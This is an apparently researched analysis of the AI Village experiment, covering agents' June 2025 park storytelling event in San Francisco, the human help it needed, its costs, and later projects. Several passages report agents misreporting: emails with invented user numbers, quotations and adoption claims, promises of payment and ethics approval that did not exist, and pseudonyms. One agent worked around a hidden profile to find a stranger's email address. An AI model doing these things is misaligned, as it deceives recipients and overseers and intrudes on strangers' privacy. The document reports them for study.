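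By Monday 16 June, two days before the event, the agents believed that nobody had signed up. They had spent days searching Google Drive for 93 contacts that did not exist, and the previous Friday Binksmith had told them that they were wrong to remember losing sign-ups. On Monday, in their first full two-hour session since his message, Claude Opus 4 checked the form itself and found eight responses.

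The agents got eight sign-ups from about 400 followers, a rate of 2%. This was far short of the target, but it gave them their first list of real people who had asked to come.

### Three volunteers

After the search for the contact list ended, the operators told the agents that they would send someone to film the event for Twitch, a video-streaming website. The agents would have to find a host themselves.

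The agents did well at finding a host. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed to host. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted a request for a volunteer, and Larissa Schiavo answered it. Within about two sessions, the agents had three willing hosts. In the 26 days before that, they had sent eight emails to venues without getting a room.

The difference was mostly in what the agents asked for. A venue had to give up a room, usually wanted money or paperwork, and had no particular reason to care about the agents. The two people on the sign-up list already planned to be in the park and only had to agree to read aloud. Schiavo had seen the tweet because she spent time among people who discuss AI experiments. Asking also took the agents almost no effort, and it is a pity they did not try it on a larger scale. For example, they could have asked each of the eight to bring friends,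 though neither Schiavo nor AI Digest mentions such a request.

AI Digest's narrative lists Schiavo's offer under 16 June. Her own account dates it to 17 June, the day before the event, and is almost certainly right because she quotes emails with that date.

She offered to host mainly out of curiosity. She lives in San Francisco, likes trying things out with AI, was free after 6 p.m. and does not mind public speaking. She also suspected that most people would take the request for spam, feel too shy to read in public, or say yes and not turn up. She works on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, but she did not offer for the agents' benefit and was not certain that hosting would do them any good.

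Schiavo's more ambitious argument is that if people cooperate with AI agents only under threat, agents have an incentive to make threats. A record of people responding kindly to small, harmless requests might weaken that incentive. She admits that she does not know whether this has any effect, and one evening in a park is very little evidence for a future model to learn from. But the argument does explain why she took a slightly absurd request so seriously.

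### Out of contact for a day

Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied to Schiavo's offer within 15 minutes with a clear and mostly accurate email. It told her to come to the flat southern part of Dolores Park, near the toilets at 20th Street, by 6:30 p.m. for a 7 p.m. start. She would read the story, hold votes at three points, and lead a short discussion afterwards. Claude predicted 20 to 25 guests, which was much closer to the actual turnout than the official target of 100.

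It also promised a "comprehensive facilitation guide", which never arrived, and asked whether she could "chat briefly" that day, although none of the agents could talk by phone.

Schiavo did not answer at once. The agents noted that they had waited 17 minutes, considered sending an "urgent follow-up", and listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". This is odd if two other people had already agreed. Either Claude Opus 4's volunteers had not yet replied, or the agents had not told each other about them.

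She wrote back at 1:25 p.m. to accept and ask for the guide. The agents' daily session had ended at 1 p.m. She didn't know they were offline and sent two more emails, at 1:55 and 2:36. In the last one she said she would be there at 6:30 the next day and was only waiting for instructions.

Nobody replied for more than 27 hours. According to Schiavo, the agents came back online at 6 p.m. on the day of the event. The operators had evidently switched them on for the evening, and the silence suggests that they did not run that morning, when they would normally have seen her emails. She received the slides at 6:08, less than an hour before she was due to read them to an audience.

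The volunteer had agreed to stand in a park and read a story she had not seen, and the organizers had stopped answering. A less determined person might reasonably have given up. Claude Opus 4 drafted backup plans that day, and the two other volunteers might have stepped in, but they too would have had less than an hour to prepare, even if the agents had reached them.

o3 was less helpful. Besides offering Schiavo phone calls that it could not make, it insisted that it could go to the park and read the story itself. She found it bossy, and writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent that emailed her and behaved like a teammate she would be glad to have.

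### The last preparations

As usual, the agents' preparations had mixed results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped by tweeting the link to the video stream. o3 made and shared a poster that was a solid block of yellow. Claude Opus 4 used the wrong file when it tried to make a QR code linking guests to the slides, and the QR code Schiavo received with her slides did not work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the time zone, looked at Twitter, and started to check the weather but gave up. Claude Opus 4 checked the weather and found it pleasant. Both agents looked up attendance predictions, which AI Digest summarizes as "21% of 100 people". The forecast was almost exactly right if this means 21 guests, but far too optimistic if it means a 21% chance of 100 guests.

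Schiavo brought a laptop, a Starlink satellite internet terminal, and AirPods, which she used as a microphone for the stream. The terminal was probably the most important item, because mobile reception in Dolores Park is very poor and the slides, the chat with the agents and the video stream all needed a connection. The long excerpt she quotes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's email contains no suggestion that she bring equipment. The person filming, a friend of the Village's developers, also arrived on time at 6:30.

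### The story

*Resonance* takes place in a futuristic city after a "Great Resonance Event". Its hero, Elian, has a power tied to an energy called flux, which would make Elian an enemy of the state. The government turns out to be harvesting flux from its citizens. Schiavo compares the story to the dystopian novels that anyone who went to middle school in the past 20 years will remember, but with some of the moralizing and cheerfulness typical of language models.

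GPT-4.1 had written the whole story in the chat during the first hours of the project, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had turned it into Google Slides. GPT-4.1 left the Village on 22 May, so it was absent from the performance.

At three points the audience had to choose between two continuations, which made the story harder to get right than an ordinary one. Three such choices give up to eight routes, and each choice has to lead to a slide that fits what came before. Because the slides are in a fixed order, the person reading has to jump between them, and one wrong direction leaves the audience in a different plot. An agent that checks the deck through screenshots mostly sees one slide at a time and can easily miss such a mistake.

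One guest told Schiavo that the agents would have avoided some of the plot problems if they had worked in plain text or in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Schiavo agreed, and noticed several dead ends and a strange choice of colours in the slide deck. The agents had picked slides because people like them, or at least because people use them at events. They could have written and checked the story as text before making the slides.

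### Who came

The guests were mostly people Schiavo already knew. They included her fiancé, Rosie Campbell, who was one of her bosses at Eleos AI Research, and other people interested in AI safety. One guest said they had flown in from Austin, Texas, for the event.

*My pitch for the AI Village*, which Kokotajlo published six days after the event, also gives AI Digest's figure of 23 guests, though he may have got the number from the operators. The estimates of about 25 would match if the 23 excluded the host and the person filming, but this is a guess.

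It is harder to say how many of the guests the agents recruited. The form had eight responses on Monday, and about three times as many people were in the park on Wednesday. Schiavo joined in between, and her friends and colleagues made up much of the audience. She does not say whom she invited. Some of her acquaintances may already have been following the Village, which is popular with people who work on AI safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also predicting 20 to 25 guests before she accepted. More people may have signed up by Tuesday, or the prediction may have been a lucky guess. Nobody has published a list of how each guest heard about the event.

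The crowd was friendly. They had come to see what AI agents would do, so mistakes were as worth watching as successes. An audience that had come for the story might not have waited while the agents fixed the plot.

### The reading and the votes

Shortly before seven, Schiavo asked the agents in the chat whether it would make sense to begin at 7:05. They agreed, and she started reading then.

In the first vote, the audience decided that Elian should hide the power. Schiavo counted the votes and announced the result clearly so that the stream would capture it for the agents. But the agents could not hear her and could at best look at screenshots of the video, so the chat remained the only dependable way to tell them what was happening.

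The next slide made no sense, so she wrote to the agents in the chat. They edited the deck, and after a short wait the reading continued. According to AI Digest's narrative, a slide was missing content and Claude Opus 4 rewrote it while the audience waited. The recap also credits Claude Opus 4, but Schiavo writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped the most with the plot hole. Both accounts could be true if one agent answered her in the chat while the other changed the slide.

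This was the agents' best moment of the evening. They had caused the problem by not testing the story from start to finish, but they understood a description of it from someone at the park, wrote new text that fitted the plot, and put it in the right place before the audience lost patience. It helped that the fault was in a document they could edit. If the story had been printed, Schiavo would have had to improvise.

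In the second vote, the audience decided whether Elian would bring a friend called Maya into the rebellion or give up and join the authorities, but accounts of the result differ. Schiavo writes that the audience chose the authorities, while AI Digest's narrative gives the choice as "TRUST MAYA". Schiavo is the better source because she counted the votes and read out the slides that followed. Her summary of the next part also fits her version, since Elian then discovers that the regulators are covering up large-scale inequality, as someone working for them might. A recording of the stream would show which account is right.

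In the third vote, which nobody disputes, the audience unanimously chose to have Elian awaken everyone's sensitivity to flux rather than reset the city's power grid. The story ended with the citizens gaining power and the city government becoming more transparent.

Schiavo said it "wasn't the best story, but it was a story". The audience chuckled at some parts, but she does not make clear whether the agents meant those parts to be funny.

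### The pizzas

After the reading, Schiavo asked the agents what should happen next. By her account, they decided she should get some food as a thank-you for hosting. According to AI Digest's recap, a visitor in the chat had the idea of ordering food for everyone. Schiavo suggested cheese pizza because it is easy to find, order and share.

The agents had no money or payment card. Claude Opus 4 tried to order pizza anyway, and Schiavo watched the agents go from one delivery website to another, unable to pay. They could have asked a guest to place the order, or asked the operators, who had paid for the computers and were following the event, but neither account mentions them trying this.

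Then a man in running clothes came over the hill. His running group was having its annual picnic nearby and had bought far too much cheese pizza from Costco, so he asked whether Schiavo's group would like some.

The coincidence unsettled several people there. A guest or onlooker using the name "imago" wrote in the chat that the agents had not ordered anything and nobody had gone out for pizza, and added, "We were all pretty spooked." Schiavo joked about simulation theory and wondered whether an agent had used a fake phone call to trick the runners into leaving their picnic. The agents had no working phone, and AI Digest says the runners were sitting out of earshot and had nothing to do with the event.

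An ordinary explanation can account for the pizza. Cheese pizza is common picnic food, Dolores Park was full of possible picnickers on a pleasant June evening, and people who have bought too much food often offer it to the nearest group. The timing was still remarkable, but the agents deserve no credit for the pizza, and their own attempt to get one failed completely.

There were two pizzas according to the narrative, but three according to Schiavo and the recap. The model that wrote the narrative was quoting a message imago wrote at the event, so the lower number was not the model's mistake. Schiavo wrote her account some days later, but she handled the pizzas. The recap links to her account and may have taken the number from it. A third pizza may also have arrived after imago posted.

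Imago's message is timestamped 02:52, apparently in universal time, which was 7:52 p.m. in San Francisco. So the reading, three votes, the repair of the slides, the attempt to order and the arrival of the pizza all happened within 47 minutes. The agents had planned for an hour. They stayed online for about another hour afterwards, which o3 spent struggling with the link.

### The survey

After the event, the agents sent out a survey asking how satisfied people were with the story and which flavours of cake they preferred. In the chat, the agents had decided to hold a second gathering with cake.

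AI Digest's summary of the following week reports 13 responses to a feedback survey. Nine people wanted the agents to take turns as leader, but the summary does not give the results on the story or the cake. The vote that went against o3's leadership had the same numbers, so it was probably the same poll. If so, some of the 13 may have been regular visitors to the chat who had never been in the park, and the total is a poor guide to how many guests replied.

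o3 accepted the result and drew up a calendar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lead from 24 to 29 June, followed by Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 for a week each. This put the agent that had found the host in charge of the days before the second gathering.

### The encore picnic

The agents planned the encore for Sunday 29 June, from 2 to 4 p.m., again in Dolores Park. They emailed Schiavo about it on Monday 23 June. She had already offered to buy a cake, plates and cutlery herself if they went ahead, because she did not want to trust them with her credit card. She now put up $100 for other supplies, and Eleos offered $250.

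This was the project's first real budget, after several imaginary ones. The agents only had to send Schiavo a shopping list by Friday evening, and she would try to buy everything before Sunday. She reserved the right to overrule strange requests and expected some, such as 74 plastic forks and no napkins.

The agents had little time for a list. On Wednesday 25 June they were still stuck on the park permit. The next day the operators gave them a new goal of competing to run the most profitable online shop. On the Friday of Schiavo's deadline, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, visitors were filling the chat with invented news about a boom in squirrel merchandise, and the agents believed it. That account covers 26 June to mid-July and does not mention the picnic.

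AI Digest's recap does mention "an encore picnic", but those words could refer to a plan rather than a picnic that had already taken place. The recap came out after the shop contest began on 26 June, and it places the agents' choice of goal in the previous month. They chose the goal in May, so AI Digest probably published the recap in the last days of June, perhaps before the 29th.

The Village did not normally run on Sundays, so the agents could have taken part only if the operators had switched them on specially, as they had for the first event. Schiavo stayed connected with the Village, and AI Digest's *Village Echoes* names her as the organizer assigned to help with another event in June 2026. Her account of the first event ends before the picnic, with a promise that "at the very least, there will be cake". Neither she nor AI Digest reports whether the agents sent a list or how many people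 came.

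## What the agents did alone and what people did for them

Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the people who came to the park mostly saw the parts that had worked. They did not see the month of failed attempts or how often people had intervened. Looking at each task separately gives a better idea of how much of the evening was the agents' own work.

### The tasks

The table classes each step as unaided, prompted or human. In an unaided step, an agent began and finished the work without a human suggestion or help. In a prompted step, an agent did the work after a person suggested, corrected or ordered it. In a human step, a person did the work. The evidence comes from AI Digest's recap and day-by-day narrative, and from Schiavo's account.

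| Task | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prompted | Binksmith passed on the idea of an event for 100 people, and the agents joined it to their story |
| Text of the story | Unaided | GPT-4.1 wrote it in the chat |
| Slides | Unaided | Claude 3.7 Sonnet made them from the text |
| Place | Prompted | Binksmith told the agents to use a public park, and o3 named one |
| Date | Unaided | The agents chose 18 June, and no account mentions a human suggestion |
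| Sign-up form | Prompted | Visitors taught the agents to paste the link, and someone reported that the form was broken |
| Publicity | Unaided | Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote and posted the tweets |
| Finding a host | Prompted | The operators told the agents that they needed one, and two Claude models found three |
| Reading aloud | Human | Schiavo |
| Livestream | Human | The operators sent a friend to film |
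| Internet on site | Human | Schiavo brought a satellite terminal |
| Running the votes | Human | Schiavo counted hands and moved to the right slide |
| Repairs to the story | Prompted | Schiavo reported a broken branch, and an agent rewrote the slide |
| Food | Human | The agents failed to order any, and a running group gave away its spare pizza |
| Survey | Unaided | The agents wrote it and sent it out |

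That makes five steps by the agents and five by people, but the totals depend on how one divides the work. Schiavo's reading, counting and internet connection could be grouped as hosting, which would leave three human steps.

A few of the classes are also debatable. The agents settled the date just after Binksmith had told them to stop looking for rooms, so calling that decision unaided overstates their independence. The tweets were the agents' own, but a tweet with a broken link was of little use until visitors explained how to paste. The search for a host counts as prompted because the operators raised it, but that understates the agents' part, since they decided whom to write to, wrote the messages and answered the replies themselves.

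Everything the agents did without help took place on a computer, and everything people did for them took place in the park. In most of the steps that needed a prompt, the agents could do the work but had not noticed that it needed doing, or that their first attempt had failed.

The table does not include upkeep. The operators provided the computers and Google accounts, logged agents back in when they lost access, and ran the agents on the evening of 18 June.

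### What would have happened without each person

One way to weigh these contributions is to ask whether the event would have failed, shrunk or gone ahead without each one. The answers are guesses, since the Village ran the project only once, but some are much safer than others.

Without the instruction to use a park, the event would almost certainly not have happened on 18 June, and might never have happened. After about 20 daily sessions of work, the agents had no room, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they were close to getting one. They might have thought of a park eventually, but when o3 searched the city parks department's websites in May, it was looking for buildings.

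On the podcast, Binksmith played down his part, saying he "just suggested" a park. AI Digest's narrative calls the same message a "crucial directive", which is closer to the truth. After the message, o3 only had to pick a park, and most large parks in the city would have been suitable.

The event needed a host, but it did not have to be Schiavo. If the recap is right that two people from the sign-up list had also agreed, one of them could have read the story. Schiavo writes that the audience was "mostly people I knew", so it would have been smaller with another host. The agents might also have been unreachable without her satellite terminal, and then nobody could have repaired the broken branch.

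Without a host, the event would have failed as a reading. The 23 guests could have opened the slides on their own phones if they had reception, but they would have been reading silently instead of celebrating together.

It is less certain that the agents would have looked for a host if the operators had not brought it up. GPT-4.1's notes in May already assumed that human volunteers would run the evening, but no account mentions a search for a host before the operators' message, which came with only about three sessions left. Meanwhile, o3 was claiming that it could read the story in the park itself.

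The event would probably have failed without the people who already followed the Village. The agents found two of their three volunteers through the sign-up form and the third through a tweet, and both methods depended on people paying attention to the Village or its Twitter account. Schiavo had been only vaguely aware of the experiment. No account mentions a guest the agents reached another way, such as through a local events listing.

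There is some evidence on this from the Village's second charity drive, in 2026, when much better agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 for their predecessors. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had been the main donors the first time. She thinks fewer people followed along partly because the chat was closed and partly because the novelty had worn off.

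If attendance in Dolores Park had been lower in the same proportion, about six people would have come. This figure is only an illustration, because donating online is very different from going to a park. But the result got worse even though the agents had become more capable, which suggests that the audience mattered more than the agents' ability.

Human organizers also start by inviting people who know them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had opened and run the Twitter account, so the agents had built part of this audience themselves.

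The correction about lost sign-ups is the hardest to judge. Visitors had been telling the agents for days that the contact list did not exist, but the agents kept looking for it. If they had continued through their last three sessions, they might never have checked the real form or looked for a host, and the event would have failed. They might also have given up the search by themselves, but Binksmith's message of 13 June removed a serious risk when little time was left to recover.

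Without help with the form, the event would have been smaller. Eight people signed up through the form, and Claude Opus 4 found two volunteers among them. Schiavo could still have hosted, because she answered a tweet.

Because the operators ran the agents in the evening, the agents were online when the audience reached the broken branch. But the timing offset some of that benefit by leaving Schiavo less prepared. In an ordinary session from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m., the agents could have answered her emails and sent her the slides at least five hours earlier.

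The other contributions improved the evening, but it could have happened without them. If nobody had filmed it, people online would have missed it and the agents would have had no view of the park. The story would have had a hole in its plot if Schiavo hadn't reported the broken branch. There would have been no pizza without the running group.

Without the suggestion to hold an event, the agents would only have written an interactive story. But we can learn little from this about how well they can organize one. People still regard employees as the organizers of a conference when the idea for it came from someone else.

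### Visitors who got in the way

The table lists only the help people gave, but the recap calls humans "both a blessing and a curse" for agents with a goal. Some visitors encouraged the agents to look at pictures of cats. According to AI Digest's narrative, the agents spent hours distracted by people who posted links to philosophical texts about liberating AI consciousness. The narrative gives no exact figure, so the total time lost is unknown.

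The pranks worked because the models are very cooperative. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the models rarely dismissed anyone in the chat, even while Claude Opus 4 was keeping notes on which people to ignore.

Friendly suggestions could also waste time, as with the mascot that nobody used. Another visitor suggested that the agents keep diaries. AI Digest counts this suggestion as neutral because a diary might improve an agent's long-term memory or distract it.

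A visitor suggested that venues were not replying because emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" looked like spam. The diagnosis was reasonable, but the agents responded by inventing pseudonyms. o3, which already made things up too often, became Olivia Zhao, apparently because an O and a Z look a bit like "o3". The other agents started calling it Olivia among themselves. There is no account of a venue replying because of the new names.

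Even so, the agents probably lost less time to visitors than to their own mistakes. Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the false contact list. Visitors had not caused that, and several tried to stop it. Binksmith said the people who stayed and wrote most of the messages were helpful. In his later description of the Village, he writes that the early agents "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". He says the operators closed the chat because more capable agents could manage alone, and does not mention pranks as a reason.

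The visitors were probably a net benefit, although they could also be disruptive. AI Digest reports that at the start of the shop contest that followed, viewers solved picture puzzles for the two Claude models when asked. By the next day, they were flooding the chat with fake market news.

AI Digest's published log of the Village includes chat messages from both people and agents. A researcher with access could make a better estimate by sorting the human messages from these weeks into help, distraction and small talk, and checking what the agents did after each.

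### 192 agent-hours for 23 guests

With four agents working at once, the project's 24 two-hour sessions come to about 192 agent-hours, or a little over eight for each of the 23 guests. The agents reached 23% of their target. (Starting the count on 14 May, when the agents chose the goal, would add two sessions and bring the total to 208.)

The agents wrote text much faster than a person and used a computer much more slowly, so an agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work. The figures are more useful for showing how the agents spent their time.

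Seventeen of the 24 sessions, or 136 agent-hours, came before Binksmith told the agents to pick a park, which left 56 agent-hours. If the search for the contact list filled four whole sessions, it took 32 of those. In the remaining 24 agent-hours, an eighth of the total, the agents found the real sign-ups, recruited a host, sent her the slides and took part in the event. The true figure is probably a little higher, since the agents also worked on the form during the days of the search.

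Most of the effort therefore had no effect on the evening, with the story and slides as the main exception. A person could probably have arranged a park reading for 20 acquaintances in one afternoon.

The operators also paid for computing, which Binksmith put at about $3,000 a month. The project lasted slightly more than a month of weekdays, so its share was roughly $3,300, or about $140 per guest. (Dividing $3,000 by 60 hours gives $50 an hour, although the podcast's host calculated $500 and Binksmith agreed that was about right.) The agents looked for a free room, and the cheapest one that o3 found on Peerspace would have cost $460, about a seventh of what the computing cost.

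Neither calculation includes the time that the operators, visitors and volunteers gave. No account records the operators' hours, so nobody can say for certain whether the agents saved any human work, though for an event this size they very likely did not.

### Was it "AI-organized"?

The operators' recap calls the evening the "first ever AI-organised event". AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, a newsletter version of the same text, uses the claim as its headline.

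The recap's summary of the agents' work is more careful than its headline. It credits them with creating the story, slides, sign-up form and website, recruiting the host, announcing the date, promoting the stream and sending the survey. As the table shows, the agents did all of these, some with help. The summary does not credit them with settling on a park or with any of the work on site. The recap also says that the agents run "(mostly) autonomously" and mentions the park instruction further down. The full text gives a reasonable picture, but the headline alone doesn't show that an operator had to end the venue search.

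Tekofsky writes in her review of February 2026 that the agents brought 23 people together "with active human participation in chat", which is more accurate. The operators' instructions, the lesson in pasting links and the correction about lost sign-ups all came through the chat. But the phrase suggests that people only gave advice, and it leaves out those who did the physical work in the park. Elsewhere in the review she calls the Village's agents "semi-autonomous", which better describes how they worked on this event.

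The third description comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who surveyed ten projects that set agents long tasks in realistic settings. An appendix to their paper sums up the human role in each. The Village is one of five marked "setup-only". Two are marked "monitoring", two "collaborative" and one "mixed".

The paper does not define these labels. The closest it comes is a question, used to classify evaluations, about whether humans may step in when agents meet incidental obstacles, "beyond merely setting up the environment". On that reading, "setup-only" should mean that people prepare the accounts and computers and then leave the agents alone. That label is plainly wrong for the event, because 10 of the 15 tasks in the table involved a person after the project had started, counting the choice of goal.

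The "setup-only" label may have been meant for the Village as a whole. The survey covers February 2025 to March 2026, and the Village ran for the last 12 of those months. Visitors could write in the chat for only part of that time. Tekofsky says this ended during the shop contest that began in late June, while Binksmith gives the open period as April to August. The chat was therefore closed for at least seven of the 12 months. "Setup-only" fits those months much better, though not exactly, because Binksmith writes that the operators still send between one and four steering messages in a typical week.

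"Mixed" would have been a better label for the Village, and "collaborative" for the event. The paper uses "mixed" for an experiment in which agents worked alone in one condition and with human guidance in another, which resembles the Village before and after the chat closed. The mistake is a little surprising, because Tekofsky is a co-author and had described the human participation a few months earlier. But the label is a single entry in a table of ten projects, and the paper bases no claim about the event on it.

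The paper is more useful for its analysis of its own experiment, in which an agent published an iPhone app. Kapoor and colleagues counted five human interventions and asked why each was necessary. Four were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of credentials it had already received.

The same distinction applies to the event. Logging agents back in was incidental help, since the operators were withholding the passwords for their own reasons. The agents' lack of bodies was not a failure of organizing either. But choosing an available place and knowing whether anyone has signed up are central to organizing an event, so the park instruction and the correction of 13 June made up for the agents' own failures. The lesson in pasting links did too, though that was a failure at using a computer.

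The label "AI-organized" can be defended by the way the word is normally used. Organizers rarely do everything themselves, and often ask one friend to read, another to film, and accept food from whoever offers it. An employee whose manager tells them to stop looking at expensive hotels and book the park is still the organizer. In this case the agents wrote the story, invited the public, recruited the host, Schiavo, and told her where to stand and when. She waited for their instructions and followed them. No human wrote the invitations or drew up the programme.

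This is a good argument, and it applies to every human step in the table. An event's organizers are still its organizers when volunteers read aloud or bring equipment.

The case for saying that the agents organized the event is weaker for the steps that people prompted. A person proposed holding an event, ended the search for a room, ruled out a permit, told the agents to concentrate on attendance, corrected their belief about the sign-ups and pointed out that they needed a host. These were most of the decisions the event depended on. An employee who needed this much direction would get credit for working on the event, but colleagues would probably say that the manager had organized it, or at least rescued it. The audience also came largely to see what AI agents would do, so attendance is poor evidence that the agents were good at attracting people.

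On balance, "AI-organized" is too strong on its own, because most readers will take it to mean that the agents could have organized the event without a person directing them. "Organized by AI agents with human direction" is accurate and still gives them credit for the writing, the invitations and the search for a host. AI Digest does not describe any search for earlier cases, so the event can only be called "probably" the first, as Tekofsky puts it.

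## July 2025 to February 2026: agents without visitors recruit people to clean a park

On 26 June 2025, while the encore picnic was still in planning, the operators started the online-shop contest. Partway through, they closed the chat to visitors. According to an editor's note in Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the operators wanted to see which strategies the agents would choose and how well they would carry them out without advice from people.

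The chat probably closed to visitors in early July, since a visitor was still helping on 30 June and the contest ended on 15 July. On 30 June, Claude Opus 4 had spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed to be broken when, according to AI Digest, the visitor pointed out that the shop's name was too long. Claude Opus 4 opened its shop and reported a first sale in the same session. It won the contest with a profit of $126, about half of the four agents' combined $255. Tekofsky counts the merchandise income among the agents' achievements with the chat closed, but Claude Opus 4 had a visitor's help in opening the winning shop.

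Later projects are a rough test of how much the visitors had mattered. If people in the chat had been doing the essential work in June 2025, agents without them should have had trouble getting anyone to turn up. But the operators changed other things too. They ran seven agents for three hours a day from July to September and ten agents for four or five hours a day from October, and they kept adding better models. The operators themselves still wrote to the agents, and the public could still watch the Village, follow the agents on Twitter and buy their T-shirts. A success after July 2025 therefore shows what agents could do with an audience but without visitors in the chat.

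In August the operators gave the agents what AI Digest calls a "human use" capability, which let an agent send out a request for a person to help. This could partly replace the visitors. According to Kozobarich, when the operators asked the agents to think of uses for it, Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt, the project whose form only o3 could open. Within five minutes the agents had expanded the hunt into buried time capsules on several continents, environmental sensors and a launch that would follow the sun across 24 time zones.

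### Thirty-nine answers to a survey

In September 2025 the agents had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human participants. They chose to study how much people trust AI recommendations. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* reports that they planned 18 conditions and calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of the plan included rooms and time slots, although the agents had no building or money.

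The agents collected 39 responses, 31% of the number they had planned. On the last day, Claude Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no record of which condition each participant had been in. The survey asked for the last digit of the participant's birth year, which the agents had meant to use to sort people into groups, but no agent had built the sorting step. The agents therefore could not have answered their research question with any number of participants.

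The agents came closer to their target than they had in Dolores Park, where they reached 23% of it, but filling in a survey takes much less effort than spending an evening in a park. They also had human help, even though the chat was closed. On the fourth day, Zak told them to stop planning and start the experiment. Their free survey account accepted only ten responses, so he paid $59 a month for a better one. The operators also sent three messages to stop the agents from promising participants payment, confidentiality and ethics approval that did not exist.

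The operators reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers, and Tekofsky writes that these methods worked best. Her later review describes what the agents achieved while the chat was closed, including this survey, as "almost fully autonomous". That overstates the agents' autonomy here, because the survey would have stopped at ten responses if the operators had not provided money.

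The tweet was probably the most useful of the three methods. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote to more than 25 professors but got almost no participants. Most requests for human helpers timed out, and one helper posted the survey in only one online community instead of the eight the agents wanted. A tweet mainly reaches people who already follow the account, so the agents were again relying on the Village's existing audience.

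### Unsolicited email and the rule against it

In October the operators asked the agents to reduce global poverty, and in November to create a popular daily puzzle game. To promote the results, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to strangers, most of which contained false claims and were misaddressed.

Many of the false claims in the poverty emails came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's misreading of one charity's rejection. The agents also made things up in the puzzle emails, without a similar misreading to start from. AI Village reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told people that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" were using the game, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers and quotations from happy teachers. The emails tended to be accurate at first and to become less so after five or ten messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, but it may have stopped before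 the point where the other agents' emails started to become inaccurate.

The operators did not ban such emails at this stage. On 22 December they asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people, and to confirm each time that the person appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers and scientists. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a running tally reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, but the agents had received one confirmed warm reply, from someone who canes chairs. The agents carefully checked that each email had been sent, which was easy to count, but paid much less attention to whether the recipients were pleased.

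Some recipients objected. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied only "Stop." Rob Pike, one of the creators of the language Go, posted a furious public response. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, traced the email to Pike through the Village's published log. Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it.

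Willison objected mainly that the operators let software take up strangers' time without a person reviewing the messages first. This is a stronger complaint than one about the agents' mistakes, because it would still apply if the models were better. The email to Pike was polite and broadly accurate, and Pike still did not want it. Binksmith replied that the agents needed email so that the operators could test them on real tasks, including in-person events. He conceded that the operators should probably have added a rule when the agents began writing to charities.

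On 26 December the agents were told not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Half an hour later Binksmith added that they should not post comments or offer code on GitHub, a website for sharing software projects. No technical barrier enforced these instructions. Willison first thought the operators should have disabled the email accounts instead, but then realized that an agent with a web browser could open another one.

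The rule still lets agents recruit people by publishing an appeal and replying to anyone who responds. In June 2025, it would have blocked their unsuccessful emails to venues but allowed the messages and the tweet through which they found the hosts.

The rule makes it harder for agents to recruit people outside their own audience. An organizer who wants a park cleaned would normally write to residents' groups, schools and charities near it. Agents that follow the rule cannot do this without special permission, so they have to hope that somebody nearby comes across their appeal.

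### Choosing the parks

On 9 February 2026 the operators gave the agents five days, at four hours a day, to "Adopt a park and get it cleaned!" Finding a venue had taken up most of the first event project, and in June 2025 Binksmith had to tell the agents to use a park. This time the park was part of the assignment. The agents needed volunteers to pick up litter in the middle of winter, but not a room, a stage or someone to read aloud.

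The agents chose two parks from public records of calls to 311, the number for complaints about city services in New York and San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists 260 litter complaints for Devoe Park in the Bronx and 23 rubbish-related cases in 30 days for Dolores Park in San Francisco.

The agents sensibly used complaint data, but they used it carelessly. In the chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 attributed the 260 complaints to Devoe Park's whole postal district, so they show a litter problem in the neighbourhood, but not necessarily in the park. The figures also didn't indicate where volunteers might live. The agents had a small pool of possible volunteers, and they split it by choosing parks on opposite coasts.

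Several agents sent formal requests for human helpers at both parks. Nobody answered them over the next several days. While they still had no volunteers, the agents wrote safety rules, templates for recording evidence and procedures for registering volunteers.

The agents again had trouble with the sign-up form, spending hours on it without working out which of them had created it or how to read the responses. This time there were no visitors in the chat to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also worked on the 2025 event, apologized to everyone for "repeated, catastrophic failures" with the link. The agents had also planned to post from two Twitter accounts, but at least one of them did not exist.

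### Alice and the Philadelphia cleanup

The agents' most important helper was a stranger called Alice, who used the name "bearsharktopus-dev". She offered to spread their appeal on the blogging site Tumblr and later organized a group of her own. In her Tumblr tags, she described the project as "what I've always wanted AI to be", something that inspired people to do nice things without taking over their lives. Like Schiavo in 2025, she helped out of curiosity and goodwill towards the agents.

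The agents' writing also brought in at least one other person. They had published articles about litter, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a volunteer for Dolores Park had mentioned getting interested because of one about why parks get dirty. This is only one remark relayed by an agent, but it suggests that a useful article can recruit people where a formal request fails.

AI Digest concludes in its summary that people respond better when they choose to take part than when an agent formally asks them. That may be true, but the week is weak evidence for it. AI Digest does not report how many people saw the requests for helpers, or whether any of them lived near either park. Claude Opus 4's direct requests for a host worked in June 2025, but they went to people who had already signed up, so existing interest may matter more than how the request is made.

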